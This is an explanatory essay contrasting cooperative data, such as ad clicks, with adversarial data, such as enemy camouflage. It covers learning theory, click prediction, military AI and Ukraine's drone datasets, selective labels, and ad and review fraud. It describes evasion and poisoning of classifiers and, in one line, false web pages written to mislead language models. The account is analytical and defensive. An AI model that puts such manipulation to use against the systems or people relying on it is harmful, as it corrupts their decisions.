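# Learning from cooperative and from adversarial data: why AI trained on passive big data can fail against opponents

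## What is the difference between cooperative and adversarial data?

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a computer program to recorded examples instead of writing its rules by hand. An online shop can use it to predict which advertisement a visitor will click. The shop has logs of what earlier visitors looked at and whether they clicked, and a program fitted to those logs will usually do reasonably well on tomorrow's visitors. An army can use the same methods, and even the same code, to tell tanks from lorries and barns in aerial photographs. But shoppers and enemy tank crews have very different interests. A shopper gains nothing if the shop guesses wrong, whereas a tank crew may survive because the army's program mistook their tank for a barn, and they can use nets, paint and their choice of parking place to cause that mistake.

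Cooperative data come from sources that gain nothing by misleading the learner, whether or not they mean to help it. Adversarial data come from an opponent who gains when the learner is wrong and shapes the data to mislead it. The standard guarantees of machine learning hold for cooperative data but can fail badly when the data are adversarial.

### What ordinary training assumes

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. It uses features, which are measurements of the input, such as pages viewed and time of day for the shop, or outline and heat for the army. The right answer for an input is its label ("click" or "no click", "tank" or "not a tank"). In training, a learning algorithm takes a set of labelled examples, the training set, and searches for a rule that reproduces the labels with few errors. The developers then count errors on a test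 set, which is made up of labelled examples held back from training, because a program could score perfectly on its training set just by memorising it.

Researchers usually assume that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which lets them use a classifier's score on old examples to estimate how well it will do on new ones. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard form of this assumption, in which every training pair (x, y) of features and label is an independent draw from one unknown joint distribution P(X, Y), and the classifier has to predict y for new values of x that come from the same P. "Identically distributed" means that tomorrow's cases come from the same mix as the training set, and "independent" means that no case depends on how an earlier one turned out.

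The assumption guarantees a limit on how far future error is likely to differ from measured error. Suppose the shop settles on a classifier, tests it on 10,000 held-back visits and finds it wrong on 8 per cent of them. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value, puts the error on future visits between about 6.6 and 9.4 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. (The margin is √(ln(2/δ)/2n), with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.) A similar but looser bound covers error on the training set itself, provided the learner picked its rule from a class that is not too rich. So low error on a large sample implies low error on future cases from the same distribution, even if that distribution is unknown.

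Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, based his definition of learning on that last point. His examples come from a distribution "determined arbitrarily by nature", and a learner succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a rule that is nearly always right on that same distribution. Later writers named this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Valiant illustrates the reasoning with an urn of marbles. If the urn holds ten types in unknown proportions, then by his bound about 2,900 random draws are enough to give a better than 99 per cent chance that the types missing from the sample make up less than 1 per cent of the urn. Some types may never turn up, but this does little harm, since a type too rare to appear in the sample will also be rare among the marbles still to come.

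An opponent who finds out which marble the sample lacks can hand over that marble every time. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argues that attackers break both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. They send unusual inputs, so the distribution is no longer identical. Once they find an input that causes a mistake, they can send it repeatedly, so the cases are no longer independent. A classifier that is right on 99.9 per cent of its test set can then be wrong on everything the attacker sends.

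### Who supplies the examples

Data is cooperative when its source either wants the learner to get things right or is indifferent to whether it does. A radiologist who chooses and marks up instructive scans for a hospital's classifier is a helpful source. A shopper clicking through a catalogue is an indifferent one, who would click the same way if no learner were using the data. The shopper's clicks are also passive data, meaning records that accumulate as a by-product of behaviour, without the learner choosing the cases or the subjects reacting to the learner. The radiologist's scans are cooperative but not passive, because the radiologist chose them to teach the classifier.

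A strategic source adjusts what it shows in order to get a better decision for itself. For example, a loan applicant who hears that the lender's program marks people down for holding five credit cards might cancel three of them. She wants the loan and doesn't care whether the program's prediction about her is accurate, but if she is a sound borrower, she and the lender both gain when it is. An adversarial source, such as a tank crew in hiding, gains from the error itself and has no use for a correct answer.

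The line between strategic and adversarial data is blurry. An applicant who already knows he will default gains only if the lender misjudges him, so one set of loan applications can contain both kinds. Even a determined opponent wants only some of the possible mistakes. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder at a secure building with face recognition gains nothing if the system mistakes him for a random stranger, because he has to pass for someone with access. The opponent's gain therefore doesn't always equal the defender's loss, and a defender who assumes it does may put effort into preventing mistakes that nobody is trying to cause.

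### Ordinary shift and hostile change

Distribution shift is any difference between a system's training cases and the cases it meets in use. Much of it involves no adversary. For example, shopping habits change in December, and snow covers fields that were green in the training photographs. Specialists in attacks treat these failures as a separate subject. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy.

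One way to tell cooperative data from adversarial data is to ask what would happen if the army switched to a classifier with different weak spots. The tank crews would change their nets once they found out, but the snow would fall as before.

Biggio and colleagues describe how spammers began putting their messages into images in 2006 because email filters at the time examined text. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images and with signatures of known spam images. The spammers then added random noise to the images, which defeated both methods. Spammers made each of these changes in response to the filters, whereas seasonal changes in data happen regardless of the filter.

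We may not be able to tell from a single input which kind of change produced it. Goodfellow took a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, and a state-of-the-art vision model tagged it only as "material". If a shopper had uploaded that picture, it would have been ordinary shift, since people's phone pictures are messier than those in data sets. Goodfellow counts it as an adversarial example because he went out of his way to find a setting that would fool the model. The difference is how someone chose the input, and it affects how long developers can rely on a measured error rate. After ordinary shift, they can measure the error again on a fresh sample and use the new figure until conditions next change, but after hostile change the new figure is good only until the opponent reacts to whatever the developers do next.

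### Learning a cut-off from a teacher, from chance and from an opponent

The effect of the choice of examples is easiest to see in a small problem that *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses to compare ways of learning. Every input is a number x between 0 and 1. Inputs at or above a true cut-off θ have label 1, inputs below it have label 0, and the learner has to find θ. For the army, x might be the strength of a radar echo, with tanks above the cut-off. In the comparisons that follow, every label is correct and only the way of choosing x changes.

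A helpful teacher who knows the cut-off θ needs two examples. If θ is 0.3, the teacher can show 0.29 with label 0 and 0.31 with label 1, and any learner whose rule agrees with both must place its cut-off within 0.01 of θ. Moving the points a hundred times closer together makes the result a hundred times more precise, still with two examples. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) studies the teaching dimension, which is the smallest number of examples with which a teacher can single out any rule in a class. The examples must identify the rule exactly for every learner that agrees with the data, so that teacher and learner cannot rely on a secret code. Two neighbouring points are enough on a line with finitely many positions, but no finite set of examples is enough on a continuous line, because other possible cut-offs always remain between the points.

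Now let chance pick the examples, uniformly along the line, as in Valiant's setting. Suppose the learner plays safe and puts its cut-off at the smallest x it has so far met with label 1. It can then err only on inputs between θ and that point, by calling them 0. Choose a tolerable error ε and mark off the strip of width ε just above θ. (If θ lies too close to 1 for the strip to fit, the error cannot exceed ε anyway.) The learner's error exceeds ε only if no example has landed in the strip. One random example misses the strip with probability 1 − ε. All n examples miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). To push this chance of failure down to δ, it is enough to have

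n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

For ε = δ = 0.05, that is ln 20 divided by 0.05, or 59.9, so 60 examples are enough. The derivation also works for any other fixed distribution if we measure the strip by its probability instead of its width. It uses both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. Independence lets us multiply the n factors, and identical distribution ensures that if examples seldom fall in a strip, future cases will seldom fall there too.

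A learner that can choose its own x and gets honest answers needs far fewer examples than one that learns from random data. It can always ask about the midpoint of the interval where θ might still lie. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reaching an error of 0.001 takes about 10 such questions, compared with about 1,000 random examples.

Halving works just as well for an opponent who wants the learner to make mistakes. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) counts the mistakes of a learner that labels examples one at a time. The worst case is a game in which, each round, an opponent presents an x, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent reveals the right one. An opponent who can see the learner's current rule starts by presenting 0.5. If the rule gives 1, he reveals 0, and θ must lie above 0.5. If the rule gives 0, he reveals 1, and θ must lie at or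 below 0.5. Either way, the interval that could contain θ is halved, and he presents the midpoint of the remaining half next. The learner is wrong in every round for as long as the game lasts.

The opponent has not lied, because a single cut-off agrees with every label he revealed. If he knows the learner's method and it involves no chance, he can even work out the whole sequence beforehand and fix θ at the start. A learner that uses randomness still does badly. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) describes an opponent who keeps halving the interval and picks the labels at random, which causes mistakes in half of all rounds on average.

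After 60 rounds the learner has had as many examples as in the random case, and it has narrowed θ down to within about a billionth of a billionth. It would almost never be wrong on a randomly chosen input, but its error rate against this opponent is still 100 per cent, because he presents inputs only from the tiny interval where θ could still lie.

Theorists express the gap with two numbers. The VC dimension of a class of rules, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible combination, and it governs learning from i.i.d. examples. For cut-offs it is 1, since no cut-off gives label 1 to a point and label 0 to another point further right. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner. For cut-offs on the continuous line it is infinite, and *Adversarial Resilience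 in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) uses these two values to show how far apart the two settings are. Cut-offs are not unusual in this respect, and *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) calls classes with a finite Littlestone dimension "somewhat contrived". It doesn't help to measure regret instead, which is how many more mistakes the learner made over the sequence than the best single fixed rule. Some cut-off fits every label the opponent revealed, so that rule makes no mistakes and the learner's regret equals its number of mistakes. Theorists therefore also study opponents with less freedom, such as those who must draw each x from a restricted set of distributions.

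The infinite number of mistakes is somewhat suspect. It depends on an opponent with unlimited precision, as *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) points out, because each round takes one more binary digit to write down x. With finitely many cut-offs, the opponent can force only finitely many mistakes. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) gives the exact number as the base-2 logarithm of the number of cut-offs, rounded down, which follows from repeatedly splitting the remaining candidates. An 8-bit sensor reading has 256 possible values, which allow 257 different cut-offs, so a good learner makes at most eight mistakes. It predicts with the majority of the rules that still fit, so every mistake eliminates at least half of them. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) gives the same logarithmic cap for any finite class.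 But a classifier for whole photographs chooses among far more than 257 rules, and the cap rises with the number of rules.

Real opponents are also weaker than this one in other ways. A tank crew rarely knows the army's current rule and cannot give its tank whatever radar echo it likes. But the learner in the game gets the right label after every round, whereas an army may never find out that what it labelled a barn was a tank. Anyone who wants to predict the damage has to state what the opponent wants, knows and can change, and how much money or effort each change takes. Security researchers call such a statement a threat model.

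In the cut-off game the learner trains and predicts in the same rounds, but many practical systems are trained first and used afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by those two stages. In evasion, the opponent changes an input to a trained system so that the system misjudges it, as the tank crew does with its nets. In poisoning, the opponent changes or adds training data so that the system learns the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues treat poisoning as a form of teaching in which the attacker is the teacher.

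## Why does learning from passive data suit advertising better than war?

Advertising companies can learn from passive data because the people who use their websites keep supplying the right answers, quickly and mostly honestly. Armies have also collected large data sets, but their right answers come late, and the enemy partly controls which ones come.

### How a click-prediction system learns

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the system Google used to choose the advertisements on its search pages. When someone searches, the system gathers the ads whose keywords match the search. An auction then determines which ads appear, in what order, and what each advertiser pays for a click. The auction depends on the advertisers' bids and on an estimate of the probability that the user will click on each ad. Suppose one advertiser bids £2 for a click and its ad has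 a 2 per cent chance of being clicked, while another bids 50p and its ad has a 12 per cent chance. If each advertiser paid its bid, the first ad would earn the search engine an average of 4p per showing and the second would earn 6p, so a bad estimate can put the wrong ad at the top.

The system represents each showing of an ad as a list of features x, such as words from the search and from the ad. There are billions of possible features, but only hundreds are present in a typical case. Each feature has a weight, and the system turns the weighted sum w·x into a probability by a method called logistic regression:

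p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)).

The system then logs the label y as 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not. In the basic version of the method, training replaces w with w − η(p − y)x, where η is a small step size. If the system gave an ad a 5 per cent chance of a click and the user clicked, p − y is −0.95, so the weight of each feature that was present (with value 1) rises by 0.95η. If the user ignored the ad, each of those weights falls by only 0.05η, because the prediction was already close to 0. Google's version also takes smaller steps for features that have already appeared many times.

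In 2013 the system made many billions of predictions a day and updated its weights as the clicks came in. Nobody had to label anything by hand, because the system logged the same events it predicted.

Clicks are rare, so Google drops many of the searches without clicks before training. It keeps every search in which the user clicked on at least one ad, and a random fraction r of the rest. With r = 0.1, it drops nine in ten of the searches without clicks and counts each remaining one ten times, which restores the original proportions on average. Google knows the exact correction to make because it chose r.

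To measure accuracy, the system records each prediction before it trains on the user's response, so every case can be used for both testing and training. Engineers compare new and old versions of the program on identical data, because click rates vary by country and time of day. Although it costs more, they also try new versions on some live traffic, partly because a new version changes which ads people see and old logs contain no clicks on ads that nobody saw. With this much data, even small improvements are detectable. One error measure is the chance that the system ranks a random unclicked ad above a random clicked one, and Google's engineers consider a 1 per cent cut in it large.

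Facebook's system worked on a similar scale. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2014) describes a model that combined logistic regression with decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions. The system served over 750 million daily users and over 1 million advertisers. Both accounts are more than a decade old, so they are a poor guide to today's volumes.

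Click prediction works even though click logs are not i.i.d., and McMahan and colleagues do not assume that they are. Click rates drift, and the system's predictions determine which ads appear and therefore which clicks it can learn from. Because of this feedback loop, the engineers can give no theoretical guarantee for the step that corrects predictions that tend to be too high or too low. The logs are not perfectly passive either, since the system must sometimes show ads it has little data on to find out how people respond to them.

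The steady supply of new labels makes up for much of this. If tastes change and predictions go wrong, users' clicks soon reveal the errors, and the next updates adjust the weights. In a talk on the same system, McMahan and colleagues add that search ads "align incentives", because the search engine earns money only when the user clicks. Fraudsters fake clicks, but ordinary users have no reason to.

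### What war lacks, according to Goldfarb and Lindsay

The best-known argument that this success won't carry over to war comes from *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the international security scholar Jon Lindsay. They start from the economics of complements, which are goods that people use together. Machine learning has made prediction easier, which raises the value of its complements, data and judgement, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. An army that lacks good data or clear judgement will gain little from easier prediction. They conclude that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

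In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay explains judgement with a weather forecast. A program can give the chance of rain, but whether you should carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. In search advertising, the payment per click settles in advance how much a click is worth, so the company can leave the rest to the program. A commander who hears that an object is 70 per cent likely to be a tank still has to decide whether to fire, which depends on what else the object might be and who is near it.

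Lindsay attributes the difference to institutions. Companies operate under laws, contracts and shared technical standards, which keep data consistent and behaviour fairly predictable. Warring states have no authority above them, and they bluff and break agreements. He also draws on the theory of why wars start. Fighting is so destructive that two sides who agreed about their relative strength would normally prefer a deal, so if a war breaks out, at least one of them has probably misjudged the situation. On this view, a war is itself evidence that events were hard to predict.

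Lindsay then discusses eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favourable to machine learning. The table's last column follows Lindsay, and the middle column applies the same conditions to Google's click predictor.

| Condition | Click prediction | War, according to Lindsay |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs lead to well-defined outputs | A search and an ad lead to a click or no click | Hundreds of factors interact |
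| Large digital sets of input-output pairs exist, or someone can create them | Users create billions of them | Exercises supply some, but each war has many unique features |
| Feedback, goals and metrics are clear | The user clicks or doesn't | Goals are ambiguous, disputed and changing |
| The task needs no long reasoning from common sense or background knowledge | It needs none | Most command decisions need both |
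| Nobody needs a detailed explanation | Few people ask for one | Commanders demand reasons, and courts martial may too |
| Users can tolerate errors | A bad guess loses a click | Often true, but not in nuclear operations or hostage rescues |
| The thing to learn does not change rapidly | It drifts, and the system updates | Both sides keep innovating |
| The task needs no dexterity or mobility | It needs none | Fighting is physical, and even staff officers work under strain |

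Together, the second, third and seventh conditions on the list serve much the same purpose as a requirement for i.i.d. data, which the list does not include. They give a learner many past cases, a right answer for each, and some assurance that future cases will be similar.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the military side. Click prediction is one narrow task, whereas much of Lindsay's column is about commanding an army. Running an advertising company, which a click predictor doesn't do, also takes common sense and involves disputed goals. Finding vehicles in drone video is a closer match for predicting clicks, because it has a definite answer and doesn't require anyone to settle the aims of the war. The fourth condition has also become dated, since newer AI systems can reason at length, though an army can't use longer reasoning to find out which of the shapes it ignored were tanks.

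Lindsay accepts part of this objection. He writes that military information systems work well on stable problems for which an organisation has settled procedures, such as logistics and administration, and he also cites automated sensors and armed drones already in use. He therefore disagrees with the optimists mostly about how many military problems are stable. The eight conditions don't help much in settling that question, because several of them would also fail in a large earthquake rescue, where nobody is trying to deceive the rescuers. Lindsay also revives an older argument that deals with the opponent directly.

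### Parnas and the day of battle

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, published by the computer scientist David Parnas in 1985, set out his technical objections to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project for an automated system that would shoot down ballistic missiles. Parnas had resigned from the project's panel on battle-management computing because he thought nobody could write trustworthy software for the system.

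As Lindsay recounts the argument, the software has to tell warheads from decoys, so its programmers must make assumptions about how each will behave. These assumptions determine how the software recognises a target, how often it takes measurements and how it filters out noise. But the enemy builds both the warheads and the decoys, and can change some of their characteristics "on the day of battle". Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors" as a result, and he thought realistic testing before the war was impossible.

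Other military software had the same faults, but people could repair it. Parnas describes programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships, and notes from debugging on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. He thought a war fought by the missile defence would last 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time for such repairs. Google's click predictor, however, depends on continual repair and adjusts its weights whenever users do something unexpected.

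Parnas was writing about rules that people program by hand. A modern classifier learns its rules from examples, but his objection still applies because the examples also date from before the battle. The objection is limited, however, because it assumes a very short war. An army that fights for years can collect examples of the enemy's changes and update its software. The enemy also cannot change everything in a day. A crew can throw a net over a tank in minutes, but giving the tank a different gun or hull takes much longer.

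US officials drew a similar contrast with commerce in 2018, according to Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data*. Deborah Frincke, research director of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a conference that most of her audience might never have to deal with AI security, but that her agency had to expect a smart adversary to scrutinise its work. Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory said that anyone who knew a system's training data could find ways to fool it, and that the military was working on "adversarial questions which commercial is not".

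Sadler's contrast was too sharp even at the time. Email companies had been fighting spammers for well over a decade, and Sadler himself mentioned that makers of driverless cars worried about tape on stop signs and that utilities and financial firms were looking for ways to catch false data. The third official, Todd Myers of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, complained that "even Google doesn't have enough labeled training data", a shortage unrelated to enemies.

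### Ukraine's labelled combat data

Ukraine has done more than any other country to show that an army can collect labelled data on a large scale. Its drones film the front, and the commander of its drone forces, Robert Brovdi, says he receives 12 to 15 terabytes of raw video a day (Kirichenko and Davis, *Украйна се превърна в най-голямата лаборатория за военен изкуствен интелект*). Much of the army's footage goes into DELTA, a system that gives commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. The defence ministry used this material to build Avengers Labs, a platform where companies train AI for drones. By August 2026 the platform held 5 million annotated frames, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia sends against Ukraine.

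Ukraine has opened these data to its allies in stages. In June 2025 it agreed to send front-line data to British production lines (Defence Industry Europe, *UK and Ukraine sign defence technology agreement to boost drone production*). In March 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered allies access for AI training and spoke of "millions of annotated images collected during tens of thousands of combat flights" (The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*). Ukraine then reached agreements with Germany in April and Britain in August (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*).

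Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that up to a dozen British companies may work on the platform but cannot download the data. That restriction should also make it harder for Russia to learn what is in the training data and exploit it in the way Sadler described.

Some of the tasks are narrow enough to satisfy most of Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's conditions. Ukraine runs a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which began with detecting and intercepting enemy drones. It supplies ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets such as Shaheds, according to *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. A Shahed has a known shape and has to cross open sky to reach its target, so it is harder to hide than a tank in a wood. By June 2026 more than 100 Ukrainian companies were training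 models there, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

The published results are less informative than the size of the data sets. Antoniuk reports the ministry's claim that systems trained on Avengers Labs data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The head of one company claims that fewer than 5 per cent of its model's signals in training were false, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*. Both claims come from organisations with something to promote. The company's figure also describes training rather than combat, and it does not count targets that the model missed.

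### Comparing clicks with tanks

Ukraine's five million frames for training a model to find tanks in drone video are a lot for an army, but a click predictor that learns from five billion events a day learns from that many in under a minute and a half. If the frames come from tens of thousands of flights, each flight supplied between 50 and 500 of them on average. Many will show the same vehicle under the same net in the same light, so the frames are far from independent and contain less information than five million separate sightings would.

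Advertising and war differ even more in their labels than in their volume of data. An advertising company wants to know whether a user clicked, and it records that directly. With a drone image, someone has to decide whether a shape is a tank. If the enemy has built a good decoy, the annotator may label it "tank", and the program will learn to make the same mistake. Confirming the label may take a strike or a second flight, and often nobody confirms it.

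Advertising data and battlefield data both change over time, but advertising can keep up because its labels arrive quickly. Livingstone reports that Ukraine's ministry delays the release of its data to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Outside companies therefore train on vehicles and camouflage from an earlier period, and an enemy who keeps adapting can stay ahead of them.

The data may also be less useful elsewhere. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, warns that they may be less useful in conflicts with other kinds of weapons, according to Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026). Britain may face this problem early. Antoniuk reports that the first technology from its agreement will probably go to a British defence site, to protect bases from hostile intelligence gathering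 and from protesters, who look and behave very differently from Russian infantry.

A wrong click prediction costs a few pence, whereas a wrong target identification can kill civilians or leave a tank free to fire. Lindsay nevertheless thinks war often meets the condition that errors be tolerable, because commanders expect some bombs to miss. He is right that armies act on poor information all the time. But how much harm errors do also determines how a system can learn. Google can show an unfamiliar ad to a few thousand people to see whether they click, but an army cannot fire at a few thousand vehicles it is unsure about to see which ones were tanks.

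Unlike search users, tank crews also have a reason to hide, and hiding affects the labels as well as the images. A picture of a well-hidden tank never enters the training set labeled as a tank.

### Selective labels

This is called the selective labels problem: only some cases have labels, and past decisions or the opponent's success in hiding determine which ones. It occurs in peaceful settings too. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan, and Google learns whether someone would click on an ad only if it shows the ad. But Google has a list of the ads it didn't show, so it can collect some of the missing labels by showing those ads later. An army can't do this with the tanks it failed to notice, because it has no list of them.

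Suppose 1,000 hostile vehicles pass an army's cameras. Their crews have disguised 600 of them crudely and 400 well. The army's program detects 90 per cent of the crudely disguised vehicles and 10 per cent of the well-disguised ones.

| | Crude | Disguised | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles present | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Caught, so labelled hostile | 540 | 40 | 580 |
| Missed | 60 | 360 | 420 |

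The army's labelled record holds 580 hostile vehicles, of which 40 are disguised. That is 7 per cent, but disguised vehicles make up 40 per cent of all the hostile vehicles. The program catches 58 per cent of hostile vehicles, but nobody can calculate this from the record, because the 420 missed vehicles are not in it.

Testing on held-back examples does not reveal the error if those examples come from the same record. A second program might catch the same shares of crude and disguised vehicles as the first but make its mistakes independently. Tested on the 580 recorded vehicles, it would catch about 486 of the crude ones and 4 of the disguised ones, a score of 84 per cent, but in the field it would catch 58 per cent, like the first.

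The record can also lead the army to choose the wrong improvement. Suppose one new program raises the catch rate for crude vehicles from 90 to 95 per cent, while another raises the rate for disguised vehicles from 10 to 30 per cent. The first looks better on the recorded vehicles, where it adds 27 catches and the second adds only 8, but across all 1,000 vehicles the second adds 80 and the first only 30. Collecting ten times as much footage in the same way wouldn't help, because disguised vehicles would still make up 7 per cent of the record. In practice the bias is likely to be worse than these figures suggest, because the 40 disguised vehicles the army caught were probably the worst disguised of the 400.

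Google's correction for its thinned-out logs would work here if the army knew its catch rates. Dividing 540 by 0.9 gives 600 crude vehicles, and dividing 40 by 0.1 gives 400 disguised ones. But Google chooses its sampling fraction, whereas the army would have to know how often it misses disguised vehicles, which is what it is trying to find out. If it believed it caught half of them, it would estimate 80 disguised vehicles instead of 400.

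User feedback has the same gap when it covers only what a system has flagged. According to Breaking Defense, Frincke described in 2018 how NSA analysts gave the system's output a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Such votes can correct false alarms, but analysts cannot vote on findings the system never showed them.

A defender who can check cases at random can estimate what its program misses. If the army could inspect one in twenty of the vehicles its program passed over, it would expect to find about 21 of the 420 it missed, 3 crude and 18 disguised, and could multiply those numbers by twenty to estimate the totals. A customs officer can do this by opening random containers, but an army can't walk up to vehicles behind enemy lines.

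Ukraine gets some of this information from failed missions. Kirichenko and Davis write that records of these missions show how camouflage, jamming, weather or air defences defeated a drone. But the records don't cover targets that nobody suspected, such as a hidden tank, because there was no mission against them.

The same difficulty makes the ministry's 70 per cent hard to interpret, since it depends on how the ministry counted the targets its software missed. If the army in the example went back over its footage and found only 100 of the 420 missed vehicles, it would divide 580 by 680 and report a catch rate of 85 per cent, even though the true rate is 58 per cent.

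## Are advertising and consumer data really free of opponents?

Commercial data have opponents too. Some website owners earn money from fake visitors, and some advertisers are swindlers. Many ordinary customers also supply data strategically. The contrast with war holds well for a typical shopper's clicks, but less well for ads, reviews, search results and loan applications.

### Fake visits, fake reviews and search spam

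Fraudsters profit from online advertising by faking views and clicks. A website owner who earns money for each ad shown or clicked can use software that imitates visitors, or redirect real people's browsers to pages they never asked for. The advertiser loses money, and any program trained on the logs learns from the fake views and clicks.

*Using Co-Visitation Networks For Detecting Large Scale Online Display Advertising Exchange Fraud* (Stitelman, Perlich and colleagues, 2013) describes how this happened at Media6Degrees, a company that picked which web users should see an ad. Its models used the websites a browser had visited to predict whether the user would do what the advertiser wanted. Within about two weeks, a measure of the models' performance more than doubled, a jump unlike any the staff had seen. They found that the models put high weights on a set of obscure, newly created websites.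 A visit to a site of Chinese videos, for instance, seemed to make someone a better prospect for cars, bank accounts and mobile phones. Some browsers had logged over 30,000 visits in a day, or about one every three seconds.

The fraudsters were apparently also sending these browsers to the advertisers' own pages, where the visits counted as successes. The models had found a real pattern, but the fraud had created it. Software is also more predictable than people, so the fakes made the models look better while making them less useful. Testing on held-back visits would not have exposed the problem, because those visits would have included the same fakes. The measure returned to its usual level once the company removed the suspect sites.

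Fake traffic is hard to measure because logs do not record what caused a visit. Stitelman and colleagues cite an estimate by the measurement company comScore that non-human traffic rose from 6 per cent in 2011 to 36 per cent in 2012. Those figures are too old to describe today's web, and non-human traffic also includes harmless programs, such as those that index pages for search engines.

Fake reviews mislead the systems that rank restaurants or products by customers' opinions, and spammers can rewrite them until they look genuine to a spam filter. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues studied this problem in *Strategic Classification* (2015), using 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site that recommends local places. They estimated how much a spammer would lose by making each change. He loses almost nothing by making a review longer or shorter, but if he removes the web address or phone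 number, the review no longer brings him business. They then simulated spammers who rewrote their reviews to get past a filter. A filter that took these losses into account beat a standard one after even a little rewriting, including when its estimates of the losses were partly wrong. No real spammers took part, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly they would find the changes that lose them the least.

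Search engines judge pages partly by their keywords and by the links that point to them, and a page's owner can add both without making the page more useful. Firms spend many millions of dollars a year on improving their search rankings, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight note in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). By 2011, work on this kind of manipulation filled a 110-page survey, Castillo and Davison's *Adversarial Web Search*. Some people now write false pages to mislead language models. Sellers also try to manipulate shops' recommendations. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), Milli, Miller and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade advice on manipulating Amazon's book recommendations.

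### Google's system against bad advertisements

An ad for counterfeit watches may attract plenty of clicks. A click predictor counts each click as a success, so it would learn to show the ad more often, even though the seller cheats everyone who buys. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes the separate system Google uses to check ads. The bad ads it lists include ads for fake goods and impossible diets, ads with hidden charges, and ads that lead to harmful software or to sites that imitate other companies' sites to collect personal information.

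The system fetches the page each ad links to and extracts features from its text, layout and links, and from the advertiser's account. For the harder kinds of violation, a coarse classifier first lets through the ads that are clearly harmless. Finer classifiers, one for each kind of violation, then check the rest. The system blocks or allows an ad automatically when the classifiers' confidence is high, and otherwise may pass it to a trained expert. Google considers both kinds of error very serious, since a missed scam hurts users and a wrongly blocked ad hurts an honest business.

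Google tried buying cheap labels from an untrained crowd, but the labels were too poor. Sculley and colleagues also warned that swindlers could volunteer anonymously and supply false labels. Google therefore pays experts to label ads and has more senior experts recheck a sample of their work. An advertiser's page may change later, so the system saves an ad's features when an expert labels it.

The system sorts ads by how suspicious they seem and sends the experts some from every level, including ads that its classifiers consider harmless. Because Google has every ad on file, it can then estimate how many bad ones it is missing, which the army in the last section couldn't do for tanks.

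New tricks still get past the classifiers for a while. When experts spot one, they can write a rule by hand and have it running within minutes, and the system drops rules that stop working. These handwritten rules accounted for less than 4 per cent of the system's overall impact in 2011, but they let Google make the kind of quick repairs that Parnas thought would never be possible in a missile defence. Sculley and colleagues doubted that anyone could model a motivated opponent accurately. They also thought that human reviewers made it harder for advertisers to work out by trial and error how the classifiers worked.

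Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. Many of these ads broke rules without trying to swindle anybody. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* links 602 million of them to scams, and Business Standard's *Google suspends 1.7 million accounts, blocks 483 million bad ads in India* (2026) lists trademark and copyright breaches among the most common violations in India.

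Google also claims that it stopped over 99 per cent of the 8.3 billion ads before anyone saw them. The rest could number up to 83 million. The percentage leaves out every bad ad that Google never caught, just as the army's record left out the tanks it never noticed. VAB, a group that promotes television advertising, complained that Google has not disclosed how long scam ads ran or how many people saw them, according to MediaPost's *Google Is Not As Safe A Place To Advertise As TV* (2026). VAB has an interest in making Google look bad, but those are the right figures to ask for.

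### Applicants who adjust to the rule

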